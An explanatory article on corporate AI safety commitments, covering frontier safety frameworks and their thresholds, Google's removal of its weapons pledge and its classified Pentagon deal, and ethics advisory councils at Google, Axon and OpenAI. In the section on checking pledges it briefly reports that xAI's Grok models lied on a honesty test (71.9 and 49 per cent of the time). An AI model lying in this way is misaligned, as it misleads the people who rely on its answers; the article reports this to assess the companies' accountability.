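# Corporate AI safety commitments and the tension between ethics and speed at large technology firms

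## What AI companies promise and how a promise can be checked

Corporate AI safety commitments are public statements by technology companies about what they will and will not do with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies have issued them since 2018, in forms ranging from a page of values to long technical documents with tests and thresholds. Most are voluntary, so no law requires them and no authority can penalise a company merely for breaking one. The same companies are competing to release the most capable systems first, and precautions take time. Whether a company keeps a promise under that pressure depends a good deal on how it worded the promise and who else has a say in it.

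### The companies

Two groups of firms make these promises. Alphabet (the parent of Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM are large public companies that first made their money in search, software, advertising or computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are newer and were founded to build AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Some of its former leaders founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later started xAI.

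The newer AI companies are no longer small. OpenAI was still private in October 2026 but had a valuation of $852 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and went public in June. Anthropic went public on 19 November with an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The newer companies also have close ties to established technology firms. Microsoft, for example, financed OpenAI, supplied its computing power and built its own assistant, Copilot, on the same technology. One difference that still matters here is that Google can hold back a model and keep selling advertisements, while Anthropic has little besides its models to sell.

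### Four forms of promise

The loosest form of promise is a list of AI principles, a short public statement of values and excluded uses that a company writes for itself. Google published one in 2018. Nobody outside Google had to agree to it, and Google can rewrite it.

Companies also sign commitments jointly with governments, as several did at the White House in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research organisation METR. The signatories promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Signing with governments makes a company's promise public and sets a deadline, but there is no penalty for breaking it. xAI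 published its full policy in August 2025, six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to such policies.

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The main part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, is the point where a model could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model that has reached this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

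Legal duties are the most binding form of commitment. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The law's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. The law lets companies decide most of what the framework contains, so a developer can limit its legal duties by promising less.

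### What a safety framework contains

In most frameworks, the company starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common paths are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The company derives a threshold from each path, and its staff test models against it, usually before release and often during training. A careless test will understate what a model can do, so the better frameworks require testers to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by retraining a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, or by connecting it to software tools.

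If a model reaches a threshold, two kinds of safeguard apply. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safety training. Deployment measures limit what ordinary users can get out of the model, through trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. These work only as long as the weights stay with the developer, so frameworks treat theft as a separate danger. Some companies also make a pause commitment, a promise to stop a release or stop training if the safeguards are not ready.

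METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Define the levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protect the model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limit misuse by people with access | 12 |
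| Conditions for halting deployment | Withhold a model if safeguards fall short | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop training if safeguards fall short | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test for everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | Assign oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the framework over time | 12 |

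All twelve companies provide for changing their own policies, and four include no condition for halting development. The counts also make the weaker policies look stronger than they are, because a weak version of an element counts the same as a strong one. Amazon states that it will not deploy a model whose risks its safeguards cannot appropriately mitigate. Naver, a South Korean internet company, writes that "in theory" there may be cases in which a system should not be deployed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts both as conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced their frameworks, so the table describes the policies as they stood in late 2025.

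### "Safe", "ethical" and "inclusive"

AI companies use "safe" in two senses, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. In safety frameworks, the word means a low risk of severe, large-scale harm. The current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, covers chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI. In advertising and product policies, "safe" also means protection from everyday harms, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm or exposes private data.

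"Ethical" usually refers to values (avoiding harm, fairness, respect for persons, decisions that people can understand) and to uses that the company rules out. "Inclusive" tends to mean that a product works equally well for people of any sex, skin colour, language or disability, and sometimes that those people helped design it. Inclusion rarely appears in the frameworks. Of the twelve that METR compared, only those of Cohere, a Canadian developer, and the chipmaker NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination among their main risks. Promises of inclusive AI therefore appear mostly in principles, which have the loosest wording.

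Vague promises protect the companies that make them. If a company promises to "develop AI responsibly" and then releases a model that gives bad medical advice, it can reply that it weighed the risks responsibly and got one case wrong. No single release contradicts the promise, so nobody can show when the company broke it.

### Three questions to put to a pledge

A pledge is easier to check when it is specific enough to fail. xAI's framework of August 2025 set an unusually plain rule that the company would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher finds this unconvincing because loss of control is arguably a greater danger in systems that act on their own.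 Either way, outsiders could see the breach and argue about it because the limit was a number. That did not make the standard a good one, since a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed despite lying 49 per cent of the time.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is far more developed, and it is much harder to show that Google has broken it. Google may release a model that has reached a threshold for misuse once it judges the remaining risk "acceptable", and it acknowledges that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis. A fair defence of this is that the science of measuring these risks is young, and a bad number can give false comfort or stop a harmless product. Microsoft defends its own qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, saying they allow flexibility while understanding is still developing. But an outsider who disagrees with the company's judgement has no agreed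 measure to appeal to.

People outside a company cannot always see whether it kept its word. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. When the Midas Project asked whether it had published any, a spokesperson first replied that the earlier evaluations applied, and then that Google had run additional ones which confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google may have done so, but outsiders could not tell from the public record. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had already been running on the new model.

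External review, an assessment by people the company does not employ, is the obvious way to check these promises, but the companies offer it only in limited forms. In the version of its framework that METR examined, Anthropic promised that about once a year a third party would review whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. OpenAI promised independent testing of some models "when available and feasible".

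A company can nearly always change the pledges in its own principles and frameworks. Some freedom to revise is reasonable, because a list of dangers drawn up in 2023 would have missed much of what models can do now. But that freedom also allows a company to remove a promise just when keeping it becomes a burden. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine developers, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

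A company can also loosen a pledge without editing it. Google's current framework has a competitor clause, which lets the company consider what other publicly available models can do. Google reasons that if rivals' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every developer adopts it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Some companies also let a senior officer decide. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on a release, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

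### What caution costs, and who pays

Keeping these promises takes work that a less careful competitor can skip. To find out whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, a company may have to run trials comparing people with and without the model, and recruit biologists to write questions. It may then have to build safeguards and test them by attacking them. Outside experts need access and time to read. This work delays the release of a model that could be earning money, and a company that never releases the model forgoes all of that revenue.

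Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay on 30 November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company put off training its next model for at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

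The benefits of a safeguard go largely to people other than the developer. If a safeguard stops a cyberattack on a hospital, the patients benefit, and most of them have never paid the developer anything. Because the developer bears the whole cost but collects only part of the value, even well-meaning managers have a reason to do less than the public would want. Competition strengthens that reason, and game theorists have modelled the effect as a race.

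Amodei has long argued that the conflict between ethics and speed is smaller than it looks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety in a "race to the top". The idea is plausible for business customers, who have good reason to avoid a supplier whose product leaks their files. Anthropic's record also fits the idea. The company received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+, and four months later made the largest stock offering ever. But SpaceX, which included xAI, had set the previous record in June, and xAI received an F, so investors seem to have been willing to back both companies despite the difference in their grades.

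Customers can also reward a company only for conduct they can observe. A bank will notice a leak of its data, but it will probably never learn that its AI supplier cut short a test of whether a model helps users build biological weapons. Nor would the bank be the main victim if someone used the model that way. Amodei concedes part of this in the same essay, warning that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

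### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics who think a company's promises are for show often accuse it of ethics-washing, a word modelled on "greenwashing". The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, defines it as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. That definition depends on a company's intentions, which outsiders seldom know, so its conduct is easier to examine. Judged by conduct, a company engages in ethics-washing if it uses ethics statements or bodies to improve its reputation or avert regulation and then behaves as it would have anyway.

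A charge of ethics washing therefore needs evidence that a company made a public claim about its ethics and that the claim did not change its decisions. Harmful conduct alone is not enough, because the company may never have advertised its ethics. A broken promise is not enough either, because a company may keep a pledge for years at real expense and then abandon it under pressure, which is a different failing. An advisory board whose recommendations the engineers were free to ignore would support the charge, while a contract refused on principle would count against it.

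In the comment *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), the philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns that criticism of AI can also become a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values and behaviours that these systems embody. Evidence about a single company can also conflict. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026 but delayed a training run in November, when no rule obliged it to. Any judgement about whether its promises are ethics-washing has to account for both decisions.

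## Google's 2018 AI Principles and the removal of the weapons pledge

Google promised in June 2018 that it would not build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. The wording was unusually definite for a list of AI principles, and the company worked hard to apply it for several years. By spring 2026, Google had agreed to supply its Gemini models to the Pentagon's classified networks, on terms that let the government decide almost entirely how to use them.

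### Project Maven and the text of June 2018

The promise followed a dispute over Google's partnership with the Pentagon on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones as part of the Pentagon's targeting work. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Pichai published the principles days later, on 7 June, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

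According to Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai and a group of experts wrote the principles in 2017, before the petition. That may well be true, but the protest would still explain why Google published them when it did. It probably also explains why the principles include a separate line on weapons.

Pichai's text began with seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Google called them "concrete standards", but they are the kind of aims that no single product can clearly violate. The list headed "AI applications we will not pursue" was firmer. It had four entries:

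- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Only the entry on overall harm let Google weigh benefits against risks. A weapon was out however useful it might be.

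Still, the list left Google considerable room. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" also narrows the ban, because a general image-recognition system is not principally a weapon even if an army uses it to find targets. Maven is hard to classify under this text. Software that picks out objects in drone video does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions come between the video and the strike.

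### How Google applied the pledge

Six months after the announcement, Google described a review system with three levels. A responsible innovation team of user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and legal experts did the initial assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases. Google also planned an external advisory group, but everyone who made the decisions worked for the company.

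*The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary from Google, likened the company's reviews to case law. Any team could ask for advice. Reviewers weighed a project's likely benefits and harms, looked for precedents, and decided whether Google should pursue it, often with changes. Their decision could then become a precedent for later reviews.

Google's review process stopped some projects. Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. In 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud unit to build a system to judge whom to lend to, and the unit expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. An ethics committee of about twenty managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. The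 committee then ruled out all deals on creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report, also describes how the executive council held back new services for reading emotions from faces.

Google lost business through these decisions, so the principles had some practical effect. However, the reports come from Google's own ethics officials. The known refusals mostly concern bias and cultural insensitivity, and none tested the weapons clause.

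The AI Principles came closest to being tested in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. A spokesperson said Google could not be sure the work would align with the principles. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* records that the spokesperson also said parts of the contract fell outside Google's government certifications, and that Google would have competed for portions of it if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. Fortune (2018) likewise reported displeasure with the single-supplier terms. Google may have given up very little for its principles, since it might not have been able to win the contract anyway.

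The company was soon pursuing defence customers again. By November 2021 *Wired* had run the headline "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon", which three senators later cited in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025). Also in 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities.

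Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. Both descriptions can be accurate if the military and the manufacturers buy the same general services as other customers. A pledge about what a company designs is weak in such cases because, once Google sells a general tool, its main remedy against a forbidden use is to cut the customer off. Google had given up that remedy in the Nimbus contract.

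Meanwhile, the reviewers' job was changing. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported more than 500 reviews in a year, over twice as many as before, most of them about putting generative AI into products. Google was also merging the reviews into its ordinary management of business risk. The ban on weapons remained, now in a list that came with a note saying it "may evolve". Gennai left her post early in 2024 and Google split up her team, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A year later, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) assigned launch decisions to "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI". Nothing shows that Google reorganised the team to drop the pledge, but by the time the company rewrote the principles, the group created to apply them no longer existed in its old form.

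### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 text with three principles, which it called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new *AI Principles* has no list of excluded uses.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No specific rule |
| Surveillance beyond international norms | Google will not design or deploy it | No specific rule |
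| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with them |
| Benefits and risks | Weighed where there is a material risk of harm, but weapons excluded regardless | Google proceeds where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

In 2025 Google dropped the exclusions but kept the test of weighing benefits against risks, which it had applied alongside them in 2018.

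James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change the same day in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. They also cited global competition for AI leadership. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, and they wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together to build AI that "supports national security".

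The post does not mention that Google had removed anything. Its points about wide use and common standards are reasonable grounds for revising a seven-year-old document, but they do not explain why Google dropped the ban on weapons. Only the argument about democracies is relevant to that decision, and Google had already allowed itself plenty of military work in 2018. Manyika and Hassabis also wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology. Pichai's text had included a similar factor, which became important in 2026.

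Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai two weeks later, objecting that the new language gave no guidelines on which technologies Google would or would not develop. They asked why Google had removed the old language, whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before starting work that conflicted with the old principles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made a similar complaint in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

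The sharpest internal criticism came later, from research scientist Alex Turner. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) reports that Hassabis assured staff the principles had not changed. Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't be talked out of it later, and that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it". Turner campaigned against Google's military contracts and is not a neutral witness, but a comparison of the two versions of the principles supports him on this point.

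### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes the withdrawal, which Bloomberg first reported in April. Google had removed its weapons pledge a year earlier, so its reviewers could evidently still stop a project without it. Turner credits the company for this.

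On the Monday that Bloomberg published, Google also amended its existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters put the value of such deals at up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The agreement states that Google does not intend its technology for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and that it "should not be used for" either. IBTimes UK describes this as a ban on those uses, but the experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) found no enforceable obligation in it. The wording supports the experts' reading, since "should not" is advice. Google also accepted that it cannot veto lawful operational decisions.

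Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google must even remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use the government wants. He read OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as giving a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undo that guarantee.

The 2018 text might not have stopped this deal, because Gemini is a general-purpose model and its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the agreement conceded to Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent the agreement set for better models. But the old text would have given staff a sentence to hold the company to. Under the current principles, Google need only judge that the benefits outweigh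 the risks. ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, found the principles' wording still in place in September 2026. It is hard to see how Google can weigh the benefits and risks of work on classified networks that it cannot veto and may never hear about.

### Why the protest failed the second time

On the day Google amended the contract, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to Space War's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," the employees wrote in a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter later reached about a thousand signatures. Google did not reconsider, and told staff in a memo that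 it "proudly" works with the US military.

The 2026 letter drew fewer signatures than the 2018 protest, which had thousands, but its signatories included senior people. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Some employees did not know about the 2026 letter. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. In 2018, staff could argue that Google would set an example by refusing. By April 2026, only Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

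Opposition continued after the signing. DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionise over the military contracts, according to Fortune's *DeepMind* page. A Google director resigned in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left in August. He had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

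In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over the American and Israeli contracts. She told Breese that she had come to see her project as "building the nice face of the devil". Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its gagging of former staff. The reversal helps people who want to speak about the contracts, which remain in place.

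### What pushed Google

There is strong evidence of government pressure in 2026. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of 9 January gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, and the treatment of Anthropic showed the possible consequences of refusing. On 1 May the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner also warned managers that Google's exposure in competition cases made it likely to give in. This is an informed guess, and no public evidence shows that Google's leaders considered that exposure.

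None of this can explain the removal of the pledge in February 2025, which came eleven months before the memo. No official is known to have asked for the change, and the only evidence of government influence is its timing. Google rewrote its principles a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration and Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. That order covered matters such as sharing test results with the government, but it had never required Google to refuse weapons work.

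Commercial rivalry is a plausible motive with somewhat better support. Google had pursued government cloud business for years, and its pledge put it at a disadvantage in that market. As late as March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes. A supplier with that reputation has good reason to delete a public ban on weapons. A contract worth at most $200 million is small for a company of Alphabet's size, so if money was the reason, Google was probably thinking of the wider government market. This is an inference from Google's interests, and no document or witness confirms it.

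Google gave geopolitics as its reason, and Manyika and Hassabis may well believe it. Turner answers that even someone who accepts the whole argument can still set conditions on selling AI to a democratic army. He had drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules meant to allow uses such as missile defence while excluding autonomous targeting without human control. Hassabis passed the draft to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment. Competition between states can explain why Google wants to work with the Pentagon, but not why Google accepted limits that the Pentagon is free to ignore.

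## Ethics councils and internal reviewers: who is asked and what happens to their advice

The committees that applied Google's AI Principles could stop a product, but everyone on them worked for Google. Technology companies have also set up councils of outside experts, who can usually speak more freely than employees but have less power over products. An adviser's influence depends largely on who appoints them, what the company lets them see, whether they can block a product, and whether the public can read their advice.

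Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. In 2022, most members resigned from the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Each company chose the members, who could only advise.

| Council | What members saw | What became public |
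|---|---|---|
| Google's ATEAC | Nothing, though Google had planned to show them a draft policy on facial recognition | Nothing, though Google had planned a summary report |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Products that Axon was still considering | The board's own reports, including one on facial recognition |
| OpenAI's council | Briefings on planned features | Its objections to one feature, through a newspaper |

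### A council that never met

In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), Google's president of global affairs named eight council members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher of digital ethics and a former deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss Google's hardest cases under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

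Two appointments caused trouble at once, MIT Technology Review reported. Dyan Gibbens ran a company developing autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Google's staff had protested over Project Maven a year earlier. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected mainly to its positions on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove James, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. The economist Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat because he did not think the council was the right forum for his work on fairness. On 4 April Google ended the council in a note added to its announcement, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

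At the first meeting, Google would have asked members to "stress test" a facial recognition policy it had drafted internally, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson explained in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019). Google had set aside a whole day for this, at least a quarter of the time it expected from members all year. The people Bryson talked to at Google seemed profoundly disturbed by what the technology could do, and they said they had looked for members who would speak bluntly.

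The staff who planned the council probably saw it as more than decoration. Google could have replaced one or two members, but it dropped all eight, and the day of testing never took place. Bryson, who had been willing to stay, had no way to insist that the testing go ahead.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon's board changed some of the company's decisions. Its first report, in 2019, found facial recognition too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon left the technology out. The chief executive, Rick Smith, said at the time that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" as well as technical ones, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Police agencies wanted the feature, so Axon was turning down likely sales. Board members said they had also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to promote legislation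 controlling licence plate readers.

In spring 2022 Axon showed its ethics board a plan for a drone armed with a Taser. In the proposed pilot, police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

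On 2 June, shortly after the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. The board had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, and members pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement. Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they could not accept that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them on a plan of this kind.

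Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He also regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product. "Why was it necessary to jump ahead like this?" he asked, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. On that timetable, Axon could have waited a few weeks for the board's report without delaying the drone.

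Axon then paused the project. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) presents the pause as a response to the advisers' criticism, but the plan had alarmed other people too, and nobody knows what Axon would have done if the nine had stayed. The vote alone had not been enough to stop the project. Advisers can also resign only once, and Axon lost most of the board members who had been willing to tell it no.

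Axon followed the advice on facial recognition for longer, until December 2025, when police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began a trial of its body cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that Axon had stopped in 2019 because the technology was not ready for responsible use, and that the company was now resuming evaluation. That is a fair reason to reopen the board's advice on accuracy, but greater accuracy does not settle whether police should identify people in the street at all. It also does less to answer Friedman, who told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting of the risks to society and privacy.

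### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI's council began with eight specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) credits individual members with helping the company decide which controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also said, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

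This was useful advice on how to build something that OpenAI had already decided to build. A harder case arose on the day OpenAI introduced the council. A few hours later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was not "the elected moral police of the world". The *Journal* also reported that he expected erotic content to increase growth and revenue.

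OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members opposed it unanimously. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find a way to access them. One member had in mind users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

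The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age, and this software had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let through about 12 million of them. The risk of dependence was harder to measure, and an adult might reasonably answer that users should judge it for themselves. Still, OpenAI had appointed these people because they study how technology affects emotions and mental health.

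OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, missed that date, and postponed the launch again in early March. Its spokesperson gave a commercial reason, saying the company wanted to work first on higher priorities such as intelligence and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely, which it confirmed to the *Financial Times*, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

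The council may have contributed to that decision. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, the subject the council had pressed it on. But the company faced other problems by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which proved hard to filter. Some employees thought the work had little to do with OpenAI's mission. At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

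Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, who saw "a pure business decision" by a company that did not want to frighten investors. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, which supports his view, as does the order of events. The council objected in January and OpenAI carried on, then stopped two months later when investors and engineers had objections of their own. The council's advice was right about the age checks at least, but it probably did not decide the matter.

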